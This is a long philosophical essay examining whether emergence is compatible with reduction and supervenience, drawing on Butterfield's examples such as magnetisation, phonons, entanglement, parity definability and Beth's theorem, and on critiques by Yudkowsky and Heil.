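The gap between finite and infinite systems can look much larger in quantum mechanics. The lowest-energy state of a finite system usually has the same symmetry as the laws, as with Anderson's ammonia molecule, yet real magnets and crystals settle into one of several less symmetrical arrangements. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, and in the standard theory only an infinite system has several separate lowest-energy states.

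Landsman tests two principles against this case. The philosopher John Earman said that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealisations, and Butterfield claims that a weaker form of emergent behaviour appears before the limit. Both principles seem to fail here, since a finite system has a perfectly symmetrical lowest state however large it is.

Landsman's answer is that this symmetrical state becomes extraordinarily sensitive to small disturbances. A model with two states, left and right, shows why. Let Δ be the energy gap that tunnelling creates between the two lowest states when left and right are perfectly balanced, and let ε be a small amount of energy by which some disturbance favours left. In the lowest state, the probability of left is

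½ (1 + ε / √(ε² + Δ²)).

In many systems Δ shrinks exponentially as the number of particles grows. If Δ is e^−N in some unit of energy and ε is 10⁻¹⁰ of that unit, the probability of left is almost exactly 50 per cent for N = 10, about 85 per cent for N = 23 and more than 99.9999 per cent for N = 30. A disturbance far too small to detect therefore determines the outcome in any large system of this kind, and no real system is free of disturbances.

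The locked block of spins behaves in much the same way. In exactly zero field its average magnetisation is zero for every N, but if N is large, even a very weak field makes it nearly +1 or −1. Both principles therefore hold, provided we compare the infinite system with finite ones that have slight imperfections. These imperfections make the laws governing the finite system slightly asymmetrical, so the symmetry doesn't break entirely by itself. But this is also true of the laboratory magnets we wanted to explain.

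### Phonons

Franklin and Knox present phonons as a case of emergence that doesn't depend on a limit. A phonon is a quantum of vibration in a crystal, much as a photon is a quantum of light. Their simplest illustration uses two equal masses in a row between two walls. A spring with stiffness k joins each mass to its wall, and a spring with stiffness k′ joins the masses to each other. The motion of each mass depends on the other. But the sum of their displacements, x₁ + x₂, and the difference, x₁ − x₂, vibrate independently. The frequency of the sum depends on k, and that of the difference depends on k + 2k′. Suppose the middle spring glows when compressed. To explain how often it glows, we need only the difference.

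A crystal works in a similar way, with a vast number of atoms. Physicists assume that each atom moves only a little compared with the distance between atoms, and they replace the atoms' individual displacements with combinations that describe waves through the whole crystal. A few of these combinations may be enough to explain how the crystal conducts heat, whereas an explanation in terms of single atoms would involve every atom. Franklin and Knox consider phonons novel because they make such explanations available. Phonons are also robust, since they survive knocks and temperature changes as long as the crystal remains roughly rigid.

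The derivation uses approximations but no infinite limit, and physicists can later put back the small effects they left out. One objection is that physicists can also predict some phonons from the crystal's broken symmetry, which does require an infinite system. Franklin and Knox reply that the infinite limit helps to explain how the crystal arises from a more symmetrical theory, but that we don't need it if we start from the crystal.

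A harder objection is that the two descriptions contain the same information. There are as many phonon variables as atomic displacements, and we can calculate either set from the other, so it is unclear why phonons should emerge from atoms and not the reverse. Franklin and Knox suggest also requiring whatever emerges to be less fundamental than what it emerges from. Fortin and Pasqualini (2024), in *Emergence-Free Duality*, instead treat the two models as dual descriptions, without emergence. Under Butterfield's definition, phonons have a stronger case for being emergent if we compare them with single atoms, because one atom can't carry a wave through a crystal. Phonons aren't novel if "novel" means that we can't define the behaviour in atomic terms, since each phonon variable is a weighted sum of atomic displacements.

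### Necessary, sufficient or real?

A singular limit isn't necessary for emergence. Phonons are one counterexample, for anyone who accepts that they are novel. Butterfield gives another from quantum theory, with a limit that isn't singular. In general, a single quantum spin can't have exact values for its components in two perpendicular directions. For the average of N spins, this restriction weakens in proportion to 1/N and vanishes in the infinite limit, where the average behaves like a classical quantity. Large finite systems approach this behaviour without any jump. An exact corner in the ordinary free energy does require an infinite system, but having such a corner is a narrower condition than emergence.

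A singular limit isn't sufficient for emergence either. Suppose a staircase of N equal steps joins opposite corners of a square with sides one metre long. The staircase has a total length of two metres however many steps there are. As N grows, it gets closer to the diagonal, which is about 1.41 metres long. The limit is singular for length, but few people would call a diagonal line emergent. Emergence would require very little if the diagonal's length counted as novel just because no staircase has it. McKenzie, however, leaves open whether a singular limit is necessary or sufficient.

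There is no good reason to think that the infinite system is physically real. Every magnet and kettle is finite, and where size makes a measurable difference, as in a thin film, the finite description is the accurate one. *Not Quite Killing It* (2025), a paper on black holes, draws on the same debate to warn against confusing the properties of an idealisation with those of the system it represents. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems* (2026) suggests that infinite systems may be essential to understanding the second law of thermodynamics, partly because the theory needs them to define what happens after an infinite time. But Earman had already allowed that an idealisation might be essential to progress in physics, and even if physicists can't understand the second law without infinite systems, it doesn't follow that any exist.

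## Is emergence the same as supervenience without reduction?

In the 1970s and 1980s, many philosophers thought that a higher-level property is autonomous if lower-level properties determine it but no finite definition in lower-level terms captures it. Philosophers call this "mere supervenience", and some equated it with emergence. Butterfield argues that either can occur without the other.

### Objects and worlds

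The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the idea with a perfect forger, who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must have the same weight and arrangement of colours as the original, so these properties supervene on the microphysical properties of the canvas. Price and authorship don't supervene on them, since the copy is worth less and El Greco didn't paint it.

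A set of higher-level properties A supervenes locally on a set of lower-level properties B if any two objects with exactly the same B-properties also have exactly the same A-properties. This is weak supervenience if we compare only objects in the same possible world (a complete way things could be), and strong supervenience if we also compare objects in different worlds. For example, if two people in the same world have asserted exactly the same things, either both have asserted something true or neither has. But someone who asserts only that it is raining in Paris may be right in one world and wrong in another. Having asserted a truth therefore supervenes only weakly on what one has asserted.

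Local supervenience doesn't suit properties like authorship, which depend on things outside the object. It is also almost trivial if we compare only actual pictures, because no two of them match exactly. Comparing whole possible worlds avoids both problems. A supervenes globally on B if every one-to-one matching between the objects of two worlds that preserves all B-properties and relations also preserves all A-properties and relations.

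Suppose each world contains two marbles with the same B-properties, and exactly one of them is P. We can match the P marble in one world with the P marble in any other. But we can also match it with the other world's non-P marble and still preserve the B-properties, so the B-properties don't determine which marble is P. Butterfield's formal definition would count P as supervenient, because it requires only that some matching preserves both the B-properties and P. The theorem he goes on to use needs the stronger condition that every matching that preserves the B-properties also preserves P.

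Global supervenience can seem too weak a condition, because it allows people's thoughts on Earth to depend on the position of a single hydrogen atom in deep space. Butterfield accepts this, agreeing with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that a definition of materialism need not exclude silly versions of it. The condition is also easier to meet if we consider fewer possible worlds. If we compare only worlds with our laws of nature, even a dualist can agree that the mind supervenes on the body.

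### Dependence without a definition

Donald Davidson brought the term "supervenience" into the philosophy of mind in 1970. He wrote that mental characteristics depend on physical ones in the sense that two events can't be alike in all physical respects but differ in some mental respect. Supervenience let him hold that the mental depends on the physical even though he thought no strict laws connect them. Kim later recalled that the relation had seemed "neither too strong nor too weak" to many philosophers who wanted to avoid both reductionism and dualism (Leuenberger 2018, *Global Supervenience Without Reducibility*).

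We can often turn supervenience into a definition if we allow the definition to be infinitely long. Butterfield explains how for the local kind:

1. Take every object that has the property P, and describe each one completely in terms of B.
2. Join all the descriptions with "or".
3. Every object with P fits one of these descriptions.
4. Any object that fits one has the same B-properties as some object with P, so by supervenience it has P too.

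The list therefore applies to exactly the objects with P. An endless list of the possible kinds of money would define money in this way. Some philosophers call supervenience "infinitary reduction" for this reason.

For global supervenience, even an infinite list may not provide a definition. Leuenberger imagines two kinds of particle, F and G, each of which comes into existence in a fixed order. If the two orders have exactly the same pattern, a further relation links each F-particle to the G-particle that comes into existence at the same time. Otherwise, it links nothing. The two orders determine the relation, but if there is no limit to the size of a possible world, a list of all the patterns they could share would be too large to form a set. Leuenberger proves that no other formula in a very powerful infinitary language defines the relation either. He grants that the problem disappears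 if we consider only worlds with our laws and those laws limit a world's size.

A more basic weakness of supervenience as an account of emergence is that it only describes how properties vary together. The surface areas and volumes of spheres supervene on each other, but neither emerges from the other. In ethics, G. E. Moore and R. M. Hare both accepted that moral properties supervene on natural ones. Moore thought that moral properties were real and wholly different from natural ones, whereas Hare didn't think they were real in that sense. Since both could accept supervenience, it doesn't explain how moral and natural properties are connected.

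### Even and odd rows

For example, if each cell in a row contains 0 or 1, the cells' order and contents determine whether the number of 1s is even, so evenness supervenes on them.

Ten cells can be filled with 0s and 1s in 1,024 ways, 512 of which have an even number of 1s. We can define evenness for these rows by listing all 512. Each entry has to mention all ten cells, because changing any one of them would make the number of 1s odd. A shorter definition says that a row is even if its two halves are both even or both odd, and then treats the halves in the same way until it reaches single cells. Written out in full, this definition contains 112 mentions of cells, compared with 5,120 in the list.

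Both definitions work only for ten cells. We need a single formula that covers rows of every finite length. In first-order logic, a formula can contain "and", "or", "not", "there is a cell" and "for every cell", but not "there is a set of cells" or "for every set of cells". No first-order formula that uses only the order and contents of cells defines evenness.

We can prove this with a game played on a row of seven 1s and a row of eight. In each of three rounds, one player picks a cell in either row and her opponent answers with a cell in the other. The opponent wins if the cells chosen in one row come in the same order as their partners in the other. He can always win. In the first round, he can answer so that the stretches to the left of the two chosen cells are either equally long or both at least three cells long, and likewise to the right. In the second, he can keep matching stretches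 either equally long or both at least one cell long, so he can always find a suitable cell in the third.

So no formula that nests "there is a cell" and "for every cell" at most three deep can be true of one row and false of the other, although one has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number. With ten levels of nesting, the same holds for rows of 1,023 and 1,024. Every formula has some finite depth, so every formula fails to distinguish odd from even when the rows are long enough. *Lower Bounds*, a chapter of a textbook by the computer scientist Neil Immerman, gives the stronger theorem that no first-order formula defines evenness, even if it can also use any arithmetical relations between the positions of the cells.

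A richer logic, one that can talk about sets of cells, does provide a definition. Suppose we go along the row and mark each cell "even so far" or "odd so far". The first cell is marked "even" if it contains 0 and "odd" if it contains 1. After that, the mark changes at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. We can then define a row as even if there is a way of marking its cells that follows these rules and marks the last cell "even". This one sentence covers rows of every finite length. *Finite Model Theory* (2025), a set of University of Washington lecture slides, contains a similar formula for rows with an even number of cells.

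### Beth's theorem

In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that supervenience guarantees a finite first-order definition in an important class of cases. Let T be a first-order theory that uses some basic terms and one further predicate, P. A model of T is a collection of objects, with properties and relations, in which every sentence of T is true. T defines P implicitly if P applies to the same objects in any two models of T that have the same objects and the same interpretation of the basic terms. By Beth's theorem, T then implies an explicit definition of P in the basic terms, which is an "if and only if" statement of the kind used in reductions.

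Such a definition makes P supervene on the basic terms. To prove that no definition exists, we therefore only need two models that agree on the basic terms but not on P. This is how we showed that addition alone can't define "less than" once we include negative numbers. Van Benthem (2026) writes in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that Beth arrived at his theorem by thinking about this method. The theorem implies that such a pair of models exists whenever a first-order theory provides no definition.

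Implicit definability is global supervenience with models in place of worlds. If the possible worlds are exactly the models of some first-order theory, everything that supervenes has an explicit definition, so there can be no supervenience without reduction in Butterfield's sense. Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson pointed this out in 1975, and Butterfield thinks the literature on supervenience has neglected it since.

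Halvorson (2019), in the textbook chapter *Semantic Metalogic*, discusses a well-known argument by Brad Petrie that global supervenience doesn't entail reducibility. Petrie described two worlds, each containing objects a and b. In the first, both objects are P and only a is R. In the second, only a is P and nothing is R. Object a is P in both worlds but R in only one, so R doesn't supervene locally on P. But the worlds differ in which objects are P, so they don't violate global supervenience. Halvorson replies that if a theory allows the first world, it also allows one in which both objects are P and only b is R. That world matches the first in which objects are P but differs in which are R, so global supervenience fails too.

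Beth's theorem doesn't apply to the finite rows, because no first-order theory has exactly the finite rows as its models. Any first-order theory true of every finite row is also true of some infinite ones. One such row begins 1, 1, 1 and continues without end, but also has a last cell, with an endless series of 1s leading up to it. The rules for marking cells settle the marks at the beginning. But we can't reach the final stretch from there in a finite number of steps, so we can mark the last cell either "even" or "odd" and alternate backwards from it without breaking a rule. Two models can then have the same cells and different marks, so the marks supervene on the cells only if we exclude infinite rows.

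Dewar's *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation* (2018) shows that constraints from the theory of ultraproducts can restore reducibility for first-order theories. An ultraproduct combines infinitely many models into one. Combining longer and longer finite rows gives an infinite row, which we have to exclude to keep evenness supervenient but undefinable.

Hellman and Thompson thought that Beth's theorem doesn't apply to scientific theories for a similar reason. Most theories in physics include arithmetic, and every first-order theory of arithmetic has non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2, .... If we count only structures with the ordinary numbers as scientifically possible, then no first-order theory has exactly those structures as its models, so something can supervene without being definable.

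This way out requires a stronger logic to state which numbers are the ordinary ones. Van Benthem points out that in second-order logic, which lets us talk about sets, we can easily produce a definition. We can define x as P if some way of assigning P satisfies the theory and makes x a P, just as we did with the marks. Van Benthem thinks such a "reduction" seems harmless to an anti-reductionist, and it does add little to the theory we started with. We could also adopt a logic in which Beth's theorem fails, but as van Benthem says, avoiding the theorem is hardly a good enough reason to choose a logic.

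Philosophers can instead accept that a definition exists but deny that this amounts to reduction. Beth's theorem sets no limit on the definition's length. Defining a picture's beauty in terms of its pigments might take a billion pages, and Butterfield remarks that nobody can rule out a definition of that length. Van Benthem suggests that a definition threatens the autonomy of the higher level only if people can understand and use it. This seems reasonable if autonomy is about how scientists work. But then the difference between emergence and reduction would depend on how long a definition people can handle, and the sharp line between finite and infinite definitions, which had made mere supervenience attractive, would no longer matter much.

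### Truth in arithmetic

Butterfield uses an example that Hellman and Thompson published in 1977 to show that supervenience alone isn't enough for emergence. The example concerns sentences about the natural numbers that contain only logical words and symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. We give each sentence a code number, and say that a number has the property Tr if it is the code of a true sentence. Once we fix what the symbols mean, every sentence is either true or false, so Tr supervenes on the basic arithmetical properties and relations.

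The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in this language defines Tr. If one did, we could use it to write an arithmetical sentence that is true if and only if its own code number is not the code of a true sentence. That sentence would be true if and only if it wasn't, which is impossible. Beth's theorem doesn't apply here either, because Tr supervenes only if we exclude non-standard models.

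Butterfield judges that Tr isn't emergent because it is not novel compared with the properties we can define in arithmetic. He links this to the fact that arithmetic determines Tr. But he can't treat determination as a general reason against novelty, and doesn't, since he thinks that much emergent behaviour in physics supervenes on the parts.

His own first test of novelty, undefinability, counts against him, because Tr is provably not definable. Tr is also striking, because anyone who could tell which numbers have it could answer every question in arithmetic. It even resembles the Cantor set. For each whole number n, an arithmetical formula defines truth for sentences with at most n quantifiers ("for every number" or "there is a number"). As n grows, these definable properties approach the undefinable Tr. If the dimension of the Cantor set is novel because no finite stage has it, we could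 call Tr's undefinability novel for the same reason.

Robustness gives a better reason to deny that Tr is emergent. Nothing about the natural numbers can vary, so it isn't clear what it would mean for Tr to stay the same under changes to them. Evenness is a clearer counterexample, again because of robustness. Rearranging the cells doesn't affect it, but changing any one of them reverses it, and few macroscopic properties are so sensitive to the state of every part. Someone who thinks evenness is novel because no first-order formula defines it can still deny that it is emergent, unless staying the same under rearrangement is enough for robustness.

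### Entangled particles

Butterfield uses quantum mechanics to show that emergence doesn't require supervenience. In classical mechanics, the position and velocity of every particle determine the state of the whole system. But two quantum particles can be in an entangled state, which their separate states don't determine.

The simplest examples are pairs of electrons. If we measure an electron's spin in any direction, we get one of two results, "up" or "down". The table compares pairs in two standard entangled states, the singlet and the triplet, with a pair whose spins are random and unrelated. The singlet and the triplet differ only in a plus or minus sign.

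| Pair | Each electron alone | Both measured vertically | Both measured horizontally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlet | Up half the time, in every direction | Always opposite | Always opposite |
| Triplet | Up half the time, in every direction | Always opposite | Always the same |
| Unrelated electrons | Up half the time, in every direction | The same half the time | The same half the time |

We can't tell which kind of pair an electron belongs to by measuring that electron alone. The two kinds of pair have parts in exactly the same states but behave differently as wholes, so their behaviour doesn't supervene on the states of their parts.

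These correlations are novel by most standards. They can also violate Bell's inequalities, which limit how strongly the results could agree if each particle carried its own instructions for every measurement. They are robust in some respects. Singlets give opposite results whenever we measure both electrons in the same direction, and a collection of singlets still violates the best-known of Bell's inequalities if we replace up to 29 per cent of them with unrelated pairs. But contact with the surroundings usually destroys entanglement quickly. Butterfield thinks no philosopher of physics would deny that such behaviour is novel and robust.

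To express the failure of supervenience as a relation between theories, he suggests a bottom theory T_b that allows only product states, in which each particle has its own state, and perhaps random mixtures of them. Such a theory can describe pairs that always give opposite vertical results, for example if half the pairs have the first electron up and the second down, and the other half have the reverse. But an electron with a definite vertical spin gives random horizontal results, so the horizontal results of these pairs would agree only half the time. No mixture of product states reproduces the whole row for either the singlet or the triplet.

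The conclusion depends on T_b. Ordinary quantum mechanics includes entangled states, and physicists can use it to calculate all the results in the table. Relative to that theory, the correlations both supervene and reduce. Butterfield accepts this and says we have to decide which theories we are comparing. One might object that any behaviour fails to supervene on a weak enough theory. For example, a theory of gases that left out the speeds of the molecules wouldn't determine temperature.

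The product-state theory, however, isn't weak in that arbitrary way. It can include everything there is to know about each particle on its own, which in classical mechanics would be enough to determine the state of the whole. The example therefore shows that the states of the parts don't always determine the behaviour of the whole, but not that quantum mechanics leaves out anything about the pair. It also doesn't count against global supervenience, since a complete description of a world would include its entangled states. Leuenberger mentions entanglement as one reason why philosophers have turned from local to global supervenience.

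### What must a duplicate share?

Butterfield's other case is an imaginary one in which some chemical behaviour needs configurational forces, which act only in certain large assemblies. The behaviour could be novel and robust, but it wouldn't supervene on a physics that has only forces between pairs of particles. Physicists have taken the idea of such forces seriously. In the 1970s Anthony Leggett suspected that superfluid helium, which flows without friction, might need them, but he then found that it didn't.

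Whether supervenience fails in this case also depends on which worlds we compare. If they all have the same configurational forces, the same particles in the same arrangement will behave in the same way, as Broad thought the parts of silver chloride do. Supervenience fails only if we also include worlds that have the pair forces without the configurational ones. The example therefore shows that emergence and supervenience are logically independent, but we can't infer anything from it about actual substances.

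If physicists discovered a configurational force, they would add it to physics, and people might then say that the chemical behaviour supervenes on the physical after all. This would be true, but only because "physical" would cover more than before. Butterfield finds the same vagueness in many discussions of the mind that mention an "atom-for-atom duplicate" of an animal without specifying which properties the duplicate must share. Hellman and Thompson similarly wrote that two closed systems of particles with identical "micro-respects" will have indistinguishable macroscopic behaviour, but they didn't list the respects. If we can keep adding to the list until it determines the behaviour, no discovery could count against the claim. In the extreme case, we could add the behaviour itself, since every property supervenes on itself.

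Entanglement makes the vagueness harder to ignore. Suppose we make an atom-for-atom duplicate of a solid that contains many entangled pairs of electrons. If "duplicate" means only that each particle, considered on its own, has the same state as its counterpart, the original could contain singlets where the copy contains triplets, and measuring the electrons' spins along a horizontal axis would show the difference. If it means that the two solids have the same overall quantum state, they can't differ in this way, because that state includes the correlations between the electrons.

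## How can an informal concept be compared with a formal relation?

Supervenience is exact once we list the properties that duplicates must share, and reduction once we fix two theories and a logic. Emergence in Butterfield's sense is informal, because in each case someone has to judge whether the behaviour is novel and robust. Butterfield can still compare it with the other two, because he only wants to show that certain implications fail, and a few clear examples are enough for that.

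Vagueness makes an implication hard to prove, but we can still refute it with a counterexample that isn't a borderline case. Take the claim that all tall people weigh more than 80 kilograms. We can refute it without deciding where tallness begins, by finding one person who is two metres tall and weighs 75 kilograms. To prove it, we would also have to decide whether people of 1.80 metres are tall.

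### Eight implications

Butterfield calls two statements logically independent if all four combinations of truth and falsity are possible. He has to refute eight implications to show that emergence is independent of both reduction and supervenience, and four examples are enough to do this.

| Implication | Combination that refutes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| If emergent, then reducible | Emergent, not reducible | Entangled electrons, relative to a theory of separate states |
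| If emergent, then not reducible | Emergent and reducible | The near-jump in the magnetisation of a large block of spins |
| If not emergent, then reducible | Neither | Chess, relative to a theory of the tides |
| If not emergent, then not reducible | Reducible, not emergent | The mass of a gas |
| If emergent, then supervenient | Emergent, not supervenient | Entangled electrons, relative to a theory of separate states |
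| If emergent, then not supervenient | Emergent and supervenient | The near-jump in the magnetisation of a large block of spins |
| If not emergent, then supervenient | Neither | Chess, relative to a theory of the tides |
| If not emergent, then not supervenient | Supervenient, not emergent | The mass of a gas |

Because reduction implies supervenience, an example of emergence with reduction is also an example of emergence with supervenience, and an example of emergence without supervenience is also one without reduction. Unrelated theories provide examples with no emergence, reduction or supervenience, and reduction without emergence is unsurprising. Butterfield concludes that only three combinations need real argument: emergence with reduction, emergence without supervenience, and supervenience without emergence.

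Supervenience without emergence also looks easy to show, since the mass of a gas reduces to the masses of its molecules and so supervenes on them. Butterfield argues for it at length because he also wants to deny that emergence is supervenience without reduction. For that he needs something that supervenes, doesn't reduce and isn't emergent. His example is truth in arithmetic, but the evenness of a row of 0s and 1s is a clearer one.

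Butterfield's definition of emergence requires an appropriate comparison class, which rules out the chess example because chess doesn't consist of tides. Without this requirement, chess might seem novel and robust compared with the tides, since no theory of the tides includes castling and the rules of castling stay the same whatever the tides do.

The table has no example of something that emerges and supervenes but doesn't reduce. None of the eight refutations needs one, but without one it might still be true that everything that both emerges and supervenes also reduces.

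For example, let T_b be a first-order theory that describes only which nodes of a finite network are linked, and let the property be that more than half of the nodes belong to one connected piece. The links determine whether a network has this property, but no first-order formula defines it. A ring of 2,000 nodes has the property, while two separate rings of 1,000 nodes each do not. Yet the surroundings of every node look the same in both networks out to a distance of hundreds of links. Whether a short first-order formula is true depends only on such limited surroundings, so it is true of both networks or of neither. The same argument works for longer formulas if we use longer rings.

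This property is novel in the sense that no single node or link joins distant parts of a network. It is also robust in well-connected networks. The internet keeps working despite random failures because its largest connected piece survives them, as Rizi (2025) notes in *What is emergence, after all?*. In a large random network with an average of ten links per node, we could delete half the links at random and about 99 per cent of the nodes would still belong to one piece. A richer logic can define the property, as it can define evenness, so the property is irreducible only if we restrict ourselves to first-order logic.

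### Does the result come too cheaply?

The conditions for reduction don't mention novelty or stability, so it isn't very surprising that emergence can occur with or without reduction. Butterfield himself says that comparing an informal notion with a formal one makes it easier for implications between them to fail. The danger is that we might judge novelty by different standards in different rows of the table. If "novel" meant "undefinable in T_b", for example, nothing could be both emergent and reducible.

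The examples pass this test if we call a feature novel when the individual parts lack it. Every molecule has mass, so the mass of a gas isn't novel. A single spin has no near-jump in a weak field, and a single electron has no second result to agree or disagree with. The near-jump is also robust, since removing a million spins from a block of a billion changes the field needed to reverse the block by only a tenth of a per cent. Evenness isn't robust, whether or not we consider it novel.

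A more serious objection is that Butterfield describes emergence, like reduction, as a relation between T_t and T_b, which fits the entangled electrons but not the near-jump. The electrons' correlations are new compared with everything that a theory of separate states describes. The near-jump is new only compared with single spins or small groups, not with everything that the theory of spins describes. The near-jump therefore shows that behaviour can be novel compared with the parts and still follow from the laws of the parts and their interactions. This is a weaker claim than "emergence is compatible with reduction" may suggest, although many authors would deny even this.

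Butterfield anticipates the charge that he chose his definitions to get the result he wanted. He replies that his senses of "emergence" and "reduction" are close to those of many other authors and clear enough to argue about. The two senses are also in tension, since a valid deduction adds no content to its premises. He avoids a very broad definition of emergence, such as finding good variables for a problem, partly because it would be unsurprising that emergence in that sense is compatible with reduction.

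Some recent papers support Butterfield's claim about usage. *To be or not to be, but where?* (2024), a physics paper, defines emergence as the appearance of properties that are novel relative to a more fundamental description and robust enough to support new predictions. Seeing these properties, it says, usually requires a limit and possibly drastic approximations. Rizi likewise requires a macroscopic description that still makes good predictions after we discard most of the microscopic detail. These definitions suggest that Butterfield's sense of the word isn't eccentric, but many of his opponents mean something else by it.

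### Which theories, and which possibilities?

Butterfield claims only that the combinations are logically possible. He grants that emergence might exclude reduction under more realistic constraints, such as particular laws of nature, but doesn't discuss which constraints to choose. This limitation is important for configurational forces, because nobody has found any. Large magnets and entangled electrons are stronger examples, because they exist and so the laws of nature must allow them.

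But even real examples don't show how common each combination is. Height and weight are logically independent, yet tall people are usually heavier. The emergent behaviour that biologists and psychologists study might be mostly irreducible, and a derivation for magnets would be little evidence against that. Butterfield doesn't claim that all known examples of emergence are also examples of reduction.

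Each verdict also depends on which theories we compare. Whether the statistical mechanics of a gas reduces to mechanics depends on where we put the ergodic hypothesis and on how much mathematics T_b contains. Hellman and Thompson argued in 1977 that statistical mechanics supervenes on mechanics without reducing to it if T_b lacks measure theory, the mathematics we need to say how large a set of states is. We then can't write the definitions that a reduction requires, but two systems whose particles move identically would still enter states of higher entropy at the same times.

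People may also choose the theories that suit them. Landsman considers a graph that is flat at −1, rises in a straight line between x = −1/N and x = 1/N, and is then flat at +1. He expects a reductionist to compare the graphs themselves, which approach a graph that jumps at zero as N grows. An emergentist would rather record only whether each graph has a break. No graph with finite N has one, but the limiting graph does. Landsman thinks this could be unreasonably strict, because it depends on one point and ignores the slope there, which is N and grows without limit.

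In *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*, Norton describes one group of philosophers who consider phase transitions a successful reduction and another who consider them a clear case of emergence. If reduction and emergence are compatible, both groups may be right about the same derivation. But they may also be talking about different theories, for example because only one group includes the infinite limit in T_b.

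### Building irreducibility into the word

Many authors make irreducibility part of what "emergence" means. Hu quotes Mainwood on Kim's 1995 definition, by which an emergent property arises from simpler constituents but "is neither predictable from, nor reducible to" their characteristics. Landsman collects several similar definitions, including one by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who took "novel" to mean unexplainable or unpredictable from information about the parts. Wayne and Arciszewski (2009) proposed that emergence in physics is the failure of reductive explanation. Landsman suspects that emergence attracts many authors mainly because it is opposed to reduction.

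On these definitions, emergence and reduction are incompatible, and no example could show otherwise. The policy has the advantages of continuing Broad's usage and reserving the word "emergence" for discoveries that would change science. Butterfield agrees that establishing a failure of reduction would be scientifically important. He mentions the chemist Ilya Prigogine, who looked for new laws that work in only one direction of time to explain irreversible processes such as the flow of heat. Butterfield reports that most experts are sceptical of this programme, but he doesn't dismiss it.

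The policy also has drawbacks. In *Brute Facts about Emergence*, Symons (2018) counts a property as genuinely novel if what came before doesn't entirely explain it. If there are any such properties, he says, we must accept some of their features as brute facts and give up the principle that everything has an explanation. It is also hard to decide what counts as information about the parts. Hempel and Oppenheim pointed out that hydrogen has the property of forming a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. If we include properties like this, we can infer everything about water from its elements, and no whole has any emergent properties. Broad avoided this result by excluding what we learn from the whole itself.

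Much of the disagreement between Butterfield and Broad's followers is verbal. Butterfield can describe what they call emergent as novel, robust and irreducible, and they can describe a magnet's near-jump as novel and robust without calling it emergent. Both uses even appear in the same text. McKenzie writes that an emergent property can't be reduced to properties of the parts, because the parts don't have it, but also concludes from Butterfield's examples that novelty isn't sufficient for irreducibility. Both statements can be true if "reduced" means "already present in the parts" in the first and "deduced" in the second.

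Mainwood describes a substantive reason for the policy. On this view, a property of the whole that we can derive from its components was "there all along" and so isn't truly novel. But no single spin has a near-jump, and neither does a large collection of independent spins. The rule for how spins interact was there all along, but the near-jump follows from it only for large numbers of spins.

Crowther, in *Decoupling emergence and reduction in physics*, wants to separate emergence from reduction more completely. Her examples include effective theories, which physicists expect to hold only at a certain scale of length or energy. She thinks a definition of emergence in terms of reduction is irrelevant to such theories, and proposes one based on the novelty and autonomy of each level. Butterfield's cases don't require this separation, since a relation can be logically independent of emergence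 and still be worth investigating alongside it.

### What remains in dispute

We can test whether a disagreement is verbal by trying to state it without the words "emergence" and "reduction". Suppose two physicists accept the same derivation of a magnet's near-jump, but one calls it a reduction and the other won't because the result is novel. They have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the two words. Butterfield says the important point in such a case is that somebody has made the deduction.

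Without the two words, we can still ask other questions, such as whether a deduction explains its conclusion and whether the two theories describe the same properties. Butterfield sets these questions aside because he can establish independence without answering them. Someone who accepts every derivation about magnets can still ask, as Batterman does, whether we need an infinite system to explain why different materials behave alike. Similarly, we can accept a law linking pain to certain neurons and ask, as Kim does, why the law holds. People also disagree about whether explaining a higher level in terms of a lower one makes it less autonomous. *Why Isn’t There Only Physics?*, a doctoral thesis at King's College London, argues that reductions can explain why higher-level descriptions are novel and autonomous. This seems right when a derivation shows which lower-level details are irrelevant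 at the higher level. For instance, calculating how differences between magnets shrink at each step of the renormalization group explains why we can ignore those differences at large scales.

### Does the word explain anything?

Some critics think "emergence" is an empty word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, argues in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that the usual definition, high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. In his view, calling a market crash emergent explains it no better than saying "It's not a quark!" People who call intelligence emergent can't make any new predictions as a result, although they may feel that they have learnt something. He suggests deleting "emergent" from such sentences to see whether they lose any content.

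Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence" but not to the verb "emerges from", as long as a specific model follows. He accepts, for example, that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. His view is quite close to Butterfield's, since a reduction provides such a model.

The philosopher John Heil makes a different complaint in *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, where he compares emergence with causation. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, but they can test their accounts against examples that hardly anyone disputes. Rival accounts of emergence, however, seem to be about entirely different phenomena. Heil also thinks that people who appeal to emergence mistake gaps in our explanations for gaps in reality. In an earlier article, *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023), he mainly criticised Wilson's account and judged the ideas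 behind emergence largely without merit.

Naming a phenomenon is different from explaining its mechanism. Herd immunity, one of Rizi's examples, protects unvaccinated people when enough of those around them are immune. If we call it emergent, we classify it as a feature of a population that no single person has, but we need a model to learn how it works and how many people must be immune. Early in a measles outbreak, one case infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. If a fraction v of an evenly mixed population is immune, one case infects about 15(1 − v) others. The outbreak dies out if this number is below 1, so v must be above 14/15, or about 93 per cent. In a real network of contacts, it also matters who is immune.

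Calling something emergent still conveys some information under Butterfield's definition, because it can be wrong, as it would be for the mass of a gas. When we call the near-jump of a large magnet emergent, we mean that single spins lack it and that it survives many changes to them. Calling something emergent can also rule out a rival explanation, such as that a queen bee directs everything her colony does. But even then, we only learn what kind of explanation to look for.

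Heil is right that no example satisfies every account of emergence. This is a good reason to state which sense we mean, but not to conclude that every sense is empty. His complaint about gaps applies to anyone who infers that life is irreducible just because biologists can't yet derive it from chemistry, but not to the near-jump, where the deduction leaves no gap.

Yudkowsky's charge holds whenever someone answers a "why" or "how" question with "it's emergent". It also holds for definitions so broad that they cover nearly everything. Calling intelligence emergent, even in Butterfield's sense, doesn't explain how neurons produce it. We also learn little from it, since everyone already knows that a single neuron can't do arithmetic and that people can lose some neurons and still think.

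## Can emergence itself be given a formal definition or a number?

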